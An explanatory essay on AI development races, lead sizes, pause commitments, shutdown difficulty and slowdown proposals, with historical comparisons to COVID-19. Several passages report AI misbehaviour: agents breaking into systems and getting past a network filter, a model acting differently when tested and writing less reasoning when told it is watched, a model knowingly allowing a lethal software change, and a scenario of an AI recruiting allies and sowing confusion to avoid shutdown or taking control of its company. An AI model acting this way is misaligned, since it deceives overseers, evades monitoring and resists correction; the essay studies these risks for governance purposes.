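The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But its own victory becomes less safe, which costs it *ε/n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

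*se ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (en)*

With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams would choose 0.2, giving an 80% chance.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. If that gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 0.4. When the leader sets its safety at 0.5, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which gives it about a 20% chance of success and an expected value of about 0.2. Holding back gives it a 50% chance of a rival's success, which is also worth 0.2, so it has no reason to race. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which beats the 0.24 it would get by holding back. The leader therefore sets its safety at the gap divided by the enmity,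 up to a maximum of 1, so halving the gap in this example would halve the leader's safety level.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *µ* set to 2. At that value, the most capable team possible leads the least capable by twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
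|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because it gives some teams a reason to take risks. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually raise the risk too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

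The percentages follow from numbers chosen for the example and are not estimates of real danger. The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, that teams agree on how dangerous a shortcut is, and that no government intervenes. Real developers disagree about the danger, and the one that worries least will probably take the most shortcuts. Some precautions help a company sell its product, which weakens the trade-off between safety and speed. On the other hand, the model leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Rival states might have that preference, though rival companies are unlikely to.

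Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared technology and joint projects, and reducing the number of teams through mergers. Their result about information is harder to act on, because outsiders need to know how capable a developer's systems are to supervise it, but rivals would learn this too if it were published. Secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

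### Four months ahead, six months of safety work

Suppose the leading company is 4 months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to do 6 months of safety work before it builds a stronger system. If it pauses all other development to do that work, the rival catches up after 4 months and is 2 months ahead after 6. To avoid falling behind, the company would have to cut at least 2 months of the safety work.

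Spreading the safety work over a year by assigning half the staff to it doesn't help. The company would get the same amount done, but it would progress at half speed and still lose 6 months. It would be level with its rival at the end only if the rival slowed to five-sixths of its normal speed during that year.

Suppose AI makes research three times as fast, and the rival follows the same path 4 months behind. Once both reach the faster pace, the lead is still 4 months, but it covers as much progress as a year of research did before the speedup. The outcome depends on whether AI also speeds up safety work.

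| | Normal research speed | 3 times faster, safety work also 3 times faster | 3 times faster, safety work no faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead at the start | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Ordinary progress in that lead | 4 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time the safety work takes | 6 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Position afterwards | 2 months behind | 2 months ahead | 2 months behind |
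| Same gap in ordinary progress | 4 − 6 = 2 months behind | 6 months ahead | 6 months behind |

In the third column, the company can do all the safety work and keep half its lead. In the last column, it ends up as many months behind as it would have at normal speed, but each of those months represents three times as much progress. The company breaks even if safety work goes 1.5 times faster and so takes exactly 4 months.

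The faster pace makes pressing on more tempting. The leader's system now looks a full year better than its rival's, so winning outright seems closer, and each month of delay loses three months of ordinary progress instead of one. A manager could also argue for postponing the safety work until stronger AI can do it faster, which is reasonable if safety research speeds up along with everything else. But the company would then be relying on an AI it had not yet checked, and if the work turned out to be no faster, the company might have used up its lead by the time it found out.

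The choice is harder when leads are even shorter. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals start a month behind OpenBrain. One, Elaris Labs, falls further behind because it keeps its model's reasoning in readable text for safety, which is less efficient. The other, NeuroMorph, finds that its model knowingly allowed a software change that killed four hospital patients. It raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%, but because OpenBrain is pulling ahead, it still deploys its next model internally without being sure it is safe. The two rivals later merge, one of the remedies in the 2013 model, but this does not remove the foreign competitor. When the American president orders OpenBrain's misaligned system to shut down, China already has a copy, and within weeks the United States is behind.

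### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain the ability to take over the world even during a gradual takeoff. He put the chance that a project would gain this ability, whether or not it used it, at 30% or more.

His argument starts with military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and modern planes fighting aircraft 30 years older would be limited mainly by their ammunition. He inferred that at several points in the past 300 years, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, an equivalent lead would take between about 4 months and 3 years to build up.

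Kokotajlo thought a company could get ahead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. If it keeps its own discoveries secret, it can still use everything other people publish, so it can know more than any single rival while making only a small share of the discoveries. He expected that if research became 10 to 100 times faster, leaks would not speed up as much, since people and institutions would still be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still needed four more years to build its own. A company might not have to sell its discoveries to raise money either, because investors had kept AI laboratories going for years without profits. If rivals formed a coalition to share research, he argued, the coalition would itself be a project that could win.

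He later found a serious error in this. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 30 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals find 10 ideas a year, the company is three years ahead. If they start finding 100 a year, it is less than four months ahead, and it would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

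He compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars speeding up one after the other as they join a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at full speed. The example of the 4-month lead, where the gap grew to a year's progress, makes the same assumption. But if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the lead in seconds shrinks. Similarly, if the rival could buy the leader's AI tools and both companies tripled their speed on the same day, a 4-month lead would become 40 days. If the leader then used AI to do six months of safety work in two months, it would end up almost three weeks behind.

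If everything speeds up equally, a decisive lead is about as hard to win as it is now. Kokotajlo concluded in his review that the original argument was wrong but that its conclusion might still be right. He still expected spying to speed up less than AI research, and thought a company that did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government if it could gain control of it through lobbying and activism. He also thought that the company itself might by then be under the control of its own AI systems.

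Whether a leading company can extend its lead depends largely on how much of its progress comes from work its rivals cannot see or copy. A company that builds its next model with its own unreleased AI is more likely to extend its lead than one that depends on published research, which its rivals can also use.

### How large the leads are now

When the AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027*, it estimated that the top American companies were no more than about two months apart at the end of 2025. That estimate rests largely on released models. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and outsiders cannot tell how they compare with those at OpenAI or Google.

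Researchers have better data on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Because most of the strongest ones come from Chinese companies, analysts often use them to estimate how far China is behind the United States. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index. The difference in score was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 figure was three months. Kokotajlo's correction implies that leads should shrink as progress speeds up. This one has not shrunk so far, though a change of one month is weak evidence.

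The lag depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Interconnects reports a lag of three to seven months on the Capabilities Index since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. It notes that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses different tests, which can make the lag look larger. Both measures run the models in a simple standard set-up, without the programming tools that companies train them to use.

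Public tests may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and found that the public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into seven or eight. The private results may overstate the gap, because researchers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

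A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that in June the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index he used, but the best closed model by then scored 60. Similarly, the 4-month lead in the example could represent either 4 or 12 months of ordinary progress.

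These estimates suggest that an American company cannot count on a lead of more than a month or two over its domestic rivals, and that the United States is perhaps four to eight months ahead of China. Neither figure covers unreleased Chinese models, which might be closer, or computing power, where the United States may be further ahead than test scores show. Theft could also shrink the lead, as it does in *AI 2027*.

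### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first AI company to adopt such a framework, and 11 others have followed. The policy set capability levels, matched safeguards to each, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026.

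Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, because of what it calls a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its chance to do safety research on the best systems. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

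An appendix sets out when the company will still delay:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
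| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two rows leave out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Such races are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and the policy contains no commitment to delay in them. The first row resembles the model's equilibrium, in which the leader takes precautions for as long as its lead allows. If every company adopted this rule, none would be bound to pause in a close race. The second row could prevent this, because a company that could see its rivals being careful would have to be careful too, but each would need strong evidence about the others.

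Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. It said that its capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company added that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company probably could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

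Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that for him the change was mainly about correcting design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next levels within two years, and he saw no way to protect them from state-backed thieves by then without something like a pause, possibly of several years. He opposed such a pause if others would not follow, because he thought it would look like a false alarm and achieve little while the evidence remained unclear. He did not rule out that stopping alone to sound the alarm could someday be the best choice, but he did not want the company to commit to it in advance.

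He also pointed out that the original idea had always included an exception. When METR proposed such policies in 2023, it suggested that a company might continue if others were rushing ahead, provided it told its staff, board and government that its work was no longer safe. Critics focused more on what Anthropic had led people to expect. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

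Anthropic softened the change slightly in April 2026, when it revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to allow for a pause in situations the appendix does not cover. The July version says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. The commitments themselves are the same, and the appendix does not specify how many months count as a significant lead. If Anthropic were the company with a 4-month lead and 6 months of safety work to do, it could stop delaying before the work was finished.

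## Contested attempts to slow or stop

Anthropic alone decides whether its policy requires a pause and when that pause ends. Staff, governments and foreign powers could also try to slow AI development, but they differ in what they can do and how fast they can act. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Who | What they can do | How long it takes | Who would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company boards and executives | Stop a training run, delay a release, cut agents off from the internet | Hours for one run, weeks for a wider pause | Investors, customers, staff who fear that a rival will get ahead |
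| Staff | Refuse work, resign, go to officials or the press | Days, if they have evidence they are free to share | Employers, colleagues who read the evidence differently |
| Governments | Sue, inspect, control chip sales, order a halt, pass laws | Days for an order, months or years for a law | Companies, officials who put the race with China first |
| Treaty partners | Limit each other's development and check for cheating | Months at the very best | Opponents of the deal in each country |

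Companies can act fastest, but only on their own systems. According to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether the company releases new models. The committee cannot delay a model at Google. A treaty could cover every large developer, but only if governments that distrust each other agree to it.

### What people did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. The steps that companies and governments took over the next eleven weeks were almost entirely voluntary.

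| Step | Counted from | Days | What stayed voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a training pause, 18 August | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents, 20 July | 29 | The pause, its scope and its end |
| Anthropic reports a training pause, 31 August | Anthropic discloses its own models' break-ins, 30 July | 32 | The pause, its scope and its end |
| Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development, 12 September | The attack begins, 11 July | 63 | Everything he proposed |
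| OpenAI announces a wider halt, by 25 September | An agent gets past a network filter, 20 September | 5 at most | The halt and its end |
| The United States and China announce a dialogue, 25 September | The attack begins, 11 July | 76 | Any limit on development |
| Six companies sign a White House accord, 29 September | The attack begins, 11 July | 80 | Signing and compliance |

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. A two-week pause would use up about a quarter of a two-month lead. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

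The pause did not settle whether OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra detected that researchers were testing it about half the time. When told that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less of that reasoning down. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez adds that OpenAI's 2025 safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

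In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace distinguished between slowing the start of training runs and slowing releases. Delaying a release protects the public from a faulty product but doesn't slow the software feedback loop, because the company can still use the model for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

OpenAI's September halt was broader, covering most work in which its most capable models used tools. The company said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so it would judge its own readiness. Accounts of the cause differ. OpenAI's report cited the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press linked the halt to agents that had probed government websites over the summer.

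In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the only one of the three measures that a company can adopt alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

The White House accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody could enforce it in court. Three days before the signing, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The dialogue with China came with a channel for reporting AI incidents and a plan for another exchange by November. The channel could help if an AI system attacked both countries, but it does not commit either country to slowing down.

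On 13 November, 125 days after the attack began, the European Union's leaders held their first summit devoted to AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, was due to brief them on its risks, but Freedom Bunker reported beforehand that they planned mostly to discuss catching up with America and China. Campaigners had called marches in four countries for the next day to support an AI treaty, according to Shapira in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit could end in a binding court order, though lawsuits of this size often take years.

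The November elections made a national law more likely, but passing one would still be hard. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding Trump's veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development, but Wiblin thinks a strong standalone AI bill would struggle to get that many votes.

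He thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies report incidents to Congress. One would require companies to secure their models against Chinese theft before training stronger ones, which could work as a conditional pause. The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, almost six months after the attack on Hugging Face, a gap longer than the whole response window in *AI 2027*.

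### Why a shutdown gets harder with delay

Suppose an official counts the harm from a loss of control as 100 units and supports a halt if it would do less harm than 100 units multiplied by the chance of losing control. Suppose also that the harm from a halt doubles every four months as hospitals, banks and ministries rely more on AI, while new evidence multiplies the odds of danger by 2.25 over the same period.

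| Month | Official's estimate of the danger | Expected harm | Cost of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 9% | 9 | 10 |
| 8 | 17% | 17 | 20 |
| 12 | 32% | 32 | 40 |
| 16 | 52% | 52 | 80 |

The official comes to think that a loss of control is more likely than not, but a halt never seems worth its cost at any point in the table. If the cost had grown by only 50% every four months, it would have been 7.5 in month 4, and the official would have supported a halt then. Keeping essential services able to run without AI could therefore matter as much as finding better evidence.

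Dependence on AI also reduces the number of people who can do the work without it. Suppose 100 people can do all of a company's work without AI, 15% of them leave each year, and their replacements have only ever worked with AI. After three years, 61 of the original staff remain. If the amount of work has tripled, they can do only about a fifth of it without AI.

Christiano predicted in October that large parts of AI development would soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, according to BetaKit, so people would have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. Officials deciding whether to shut a system down might then depend on evidence produced by that system or a closely related one. Outsiders already have little evidence to work with. Christiano complained that AI companies hold the key information, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo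 alto* (2026).

*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that an AI system trying to stay in operation could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took drastic action, ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the crisis or whether officials or technology companies were abusing it.

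Confusion could hinder a shutdown because many people would have to carry it out. Cloud companies would have to switch off customers, grid operators would have to cut power, and other countries would have to stop copies on their own soil. The AI would not have to persuade most of them, because a few refusals might leave enough copies running. Governments have cut internet access during protests without convincing everyone, but stopping the AI would be harder because they would have to find every copy of a program that was trying to survive.

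A halt could also come too late if another country already has the system. Christiano described a scenario in which the United States decides that further development is unsafe after an adversary has obtained the technology. According to Gibbs, Christiano considers this one of the most likely routes to disaster. A US pause would not stop development elsewhere, so the government would have to choose between continuing work it thought dangerous and leaving that work to a rival.

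### Christiano's case for slowing now

Christiano concludes that companies should probably slow down now, before the danger is clear. He sees a reasonable chance that within a year or two developers will want to slow down, and he thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. "We may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough," he said in a passage that Gibbs quotes.

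By slowing down, he means not training bigger, smarter models, such as a GPT-7, until companies and governments have better ways to stop later. He would not switch off existing systems. He argues in Patel's interview that laboratories should stop improving algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

Christiano's third Hinton Lecture also covered transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, according to the introduction to the published lectures. Each could remove an obstacle he describes. Transparency would give governments evidence before a crisis. Shared standards would weaken the excuse that someone else will build the system anyway, and coordination would make it less likely that the United States stopped alone.

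The argument for building ways to slow or stop AI research now depends on doing so requiring less sacrifice now than later. It probably does, because a one-month pause would lose less progress now than after research had sped up further. A manager who refuses to pause now is unlikely to agree later, when a pause would lose more.

The pause's weakness is that nobody knows how long it would last. Karnofsky thought that securing Anthropic's models might alone require several years. thezvi is less worried than most about rivals catching up, even during a long pause, but takes theft seriously. He thinks no company could protect a model from a state while running it on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A company might be able to protect a model it kept internal, but then the public would see even less of what the model could do.

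### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for slowing down AI development. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project presents this scenario as a recommendation, whereas its *AI 2027* was a forecast.

Kokotajlo described four principles for a deal on AI to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments should slow AI research so that it still advances every year but without an explosive feedback loop. AI companies should publish how they train their models and what their research computers are doing. Other companies and countries should be able to catch up, so that no small group controls the strongest systems. Countries should also be able to reverse the deal's effects if it collapses.

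The last principle addresses a danger the slowdown itself creates. Countries would go on building data centres during the deal, so if it failed, they would race with far more computing power than before. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would be ten times as large after about 3.3 years and a hundred times as large after about 6.6. Under the plan, data centres built since the deal began would be destroyed if it broke down. This could be the hardest clause to carry out, because governments would have to give up their newest data centres just as trust between them had collapsed.

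Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The project estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But the estimate depends on equipment that is not yet ready, as Kokotajlo is still asking engineers to develop the devices that would check how chips are being used.

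Kokotajlo argues that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep up with declared projects. If a secret project had 1% of the world's AI chips, and research speed grew with the square root of computing power, it would work at a tenth of the speed of a project with all of them. Over ten years it would still do about a year of full-speed work, and it could build on all the published research. A long agreement therefore gives cheaters more time to make progress, even if monitoring slows them down.

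In the plan, developers pause in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top experts, and the pause can last until researchers know how to align stronger AI. Kokotajlo expects that research to take more than a year and is not sure a decade would be enough. One reason is that a misaligned system could hide its faults, so researchers could not simply test it, correct it and move on.

The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". If the risk without a deal were 50%, a 20% chance of Plan A would lower the overall risk only to 43%, and a 5% chance to about 48%. Even if the plan is much safer than a race, it may offer little protection unless governments become more willing to adopt it.

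Timing is also a problem. In the July interview, Rodriguez and Kokotajlo discussed a president who faces the choice in 2028 or 2029, and Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In November, his group forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If the later forecast is right, the two governments would have to agree while AI was already doing much of the research, or before the president in the scenario had to choose.

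### Limits on computing power at home

Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. On 5 August, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* and called its proposals for domestic regulation tentative. On 10 November, the day it moved its forecast to 2027, the group published *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, which presented the disclosures as a first step. On 18 November, it published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which it called a concrete proposal.

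Compute allocation is how a company divides its computing power between serving customers and doing research. In the July interview, Kokotajlo gave the example of a law requiring companies to use at least 80% for customers and no more than 20% for research and development.

Suppose a law lets companies use only 20% of their computing power for research. A company that has 100 units and uses 60 for research would have to cut back to 20. To get back to 60, it would need 300 units in total, which would take about 19 months if its computing power doubled every year. A fixed percentage therefore delays research more than it limits it. For a lasting slowdown, the government would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit total computing power.

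Companies might accept moving computing power from AI research to customer services more readily than a complete halt, because customers would pay to use it. People would also keep the services they rely on. But cheaper and more plentiful AI services would spread faster through the economy, so a later shutdown would cost more.

A disclosure rule would need a way to catch false reports. An inspector could compare a company's figures with its electricity use, customer bills and records of which programs ran on which chips. Sorting the work into categories would be harder, because AI agents doing research run on the same kinds of computers as agents serving customers, and a company could list its own research laboratory as a customer. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop kits that limit existing chips to running models that are already trained. The kits would block large training runs, but AI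 agents could still write code and design experiments on those chips.

### Disputes over the price of slowing

Semafor compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Its authors acknowledge the obstacles, which Axios' *First look* lists as a gridlocked Congress, a Trump administration that had only just come around to the idea of AI safety, and tension with China. Kokotajlo replied that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience would probably not listen.

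He also answers with the example of the Soviet Union, which had cooperated with Nazi Germany before it became America's ally in the Second World War. Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project while the American and Soviet armies planned together. He expects a deal on AI to need the same constant contact between hundreds of officials. The comparison shows that enemies can cooperate without trust, but those two countries already had a common enemy that had attacked them. American and Chinese leaders would first have to agree that their own AI systems were the greater threat.

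Delay would also deprive people of the benefits of stronger AI, including any medical treatments that only a more capable system could find. Supporters of a slowdown reply that people could keep using today's models, which Semafor thinks could support years of innovation if companies built more data centres. In Plan A the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s. This answers the charge that slowing AI would mean stagnation, but it doesn't help someone whose disease only a later model could cure. The case for delay therefore depends on how much it reduces the risk to everyone.

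Critics who fear giving up America's lead object that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. That is probably true while Chinese companies copy published methods and learn from American models, but it would become less true as they caught up and had less to copy. China is perhaps four to eight months behind, so the argument supports a short American pause better than one of several years.

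Slowing AI development could also concentrate power. If only a few approved projects were allowed to build strong AI, their owners or governments might use it against everyone else. Plan A tries to prevent this by letting others catch up and by making companies publish everything except the trained models. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that publishing so much would help researchers find more efficient algorithms, until someone could build superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter would restrict research to people with security clearance and have American and Chinese officials constantly present in each other's laboratories.

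Another commenter answered that both governments would then know any dangerous algorithm, and each could run it secretly. Kokotajlo's team thought restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, though it was open to stricter limits with enough political support. The group also outlines Plan S, a much longer halt, and says it might be even better than Plan A. Openness protects the public against a small group with secret AI, but it can also let a dangerous discovery spread. Whether openness or secrecy is better depends on how soon researchers might find a method that no longer needs a large data centre, which nobody knows.

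David Dalrymple, a researcher known as Davidad, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) that global coordination on safe AI use is no longer plausible. He considers the crucial question to be whether aligned AI systems can recognise shared ideas of good and form defensive coalitions. His approach would not require the US and China to agree, but people would have to identify which AI systems were aligned before relying on them for protection.

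## Past crises that unfolded over months

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to stop an AI system that was taking control, but governments have often had weeks or months to deal with other dangers, and historians and public inquiries have studied how they used the time. Crises as different as a pandemic and a seizure of power can be compared using three dates. The first readable warning is the earliest sign that a careful observer could have recognised as serious. The first effective response is the earliest step that visibly changed the course of events. The point of no return has the same meaning as it does for AI, except that people stood to lose peace, public health or a constitution. Choosing the dates takes judgement, and warnings look clearer to anyone who knows how the crisis ended.

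### COVID-19 from January to March 2020

On 30 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the cases the next day. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up, describes how some governments reacted at once. By 1 January Taiwan and Hong Kong had said they would screen travellers. Thailand opened its emergency operations centre by 4 January, nine days before it reported a case, and Singapore set up a task force the day before its first confirmed case. Most of these early responders had experienced SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, or MERS, another coronavirus disease.

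Elsewhere, people disputed what the notices meant. *Comparing the Scope and Efficacy of COVID-19 Response Strategies in 16 Countries* says that on 11 January an expert sent from Beijing called the spread "controlled", while Wuhan's health commission reported no evidence that people were infecting each other. WHO warned that they might be, but until 19 January it kept saying it had no definitive evidence. On 22 and 23 January its emergency committee split over whether to declare an international emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. According to Gulf News, the Panel later judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria on 22 January.

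The virus was taking hold in Europe and America at about the same time. *The emergence of SARS-CoV-2 in Europe and North America* (Worobey, Pekar and colleagues, 2020) used genetic sequences to estimate when the strains behind three outbreaks arrived: around 28 January for Italy's, 1 February for Washington state's and 12 February for New York's largest cluster. Each date could be wrong by a week or more. Health workers had stopped two earlier arrivals. In Bavaria, rapid testing and isolation ended an outbreak among 16 employees of a car-parts company, and in Washington state the first known American patient apparently infected nobody else. Few people recognised these successes. In February about 40,000 US residents came home from China after screening that some described as cursory.

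*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave* (Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that by early March 2020, surveillance in Europe and the United States had caught only 1 to 4 in every 100 COVID-19 infections. Testing was scarce, and most countries tested only people with symptoms who had travelled from China.

If officials know of 100 infections when there are really 10,000, they are seeing the outbreak as it was between six and seven doublings earlier. The American epidemic was doubling every 2.68 days in early March, so missing 99 infections out of 100 put the known figures about 18 days out of date. Even if officials had found 4 in 100, they would have been about 12 days behind.

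The British government reacted late even by European standards. *Tracking the onset date of the community spread of SARS-CoV-2 in western countries* estimates that community spread in the UK began between 28 January and 12 February, depending on how many infected travellers started it. The government brought in its first general restrictions on 16 March, five to seven weeks later. Until mid-March, its scientists planned to use milder measures to produce a manageable wave over the summer. The BBC reported that they later admitted underestimating how fast the virus spread and overestimating their ability to control it. According to Pym, the BBC's health editor, containment had failed by 12 March, but England's chief medical officer did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon it.

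By 13 March 2020 it was clear that the UK had several times as many cases as officials had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, the inquiry's chair, Hallett, called the response "too little, too late". She cited modelling that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. If the government had issued the 16 March advice sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

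The UK governments were slow to act again in autumn 2020. The Welsh government, for example, received advice on 5 October to tighten its rules and did so on 23 October. By 2021, after a year and more than one lockdown, the governments had learned something from these delays. When the Delta variant appeared, all four delayed relaxing restrictions until more people had been vaccinated.

The point of no return depends on whether the goal is to contain the virus worldwide or to prevent most deaths in a single country. China's lockdown sharply reduced transmission in a much larger outbreak than Italy's, so the virus could still be suppressed after it had begun to spread in a community. The Panel called February "a lost month of opportunity to contain the outbreak", and by the end of that month 53 countries had confirmed cases. The world therefore probably lost its chance to contain the virus between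 late January and the end of February, four to nine weeks after the first warning. Individual countries could still prevent most deaths, as New Zealand did by locking down on 25 March.

### Krakovna's comparison and its critics

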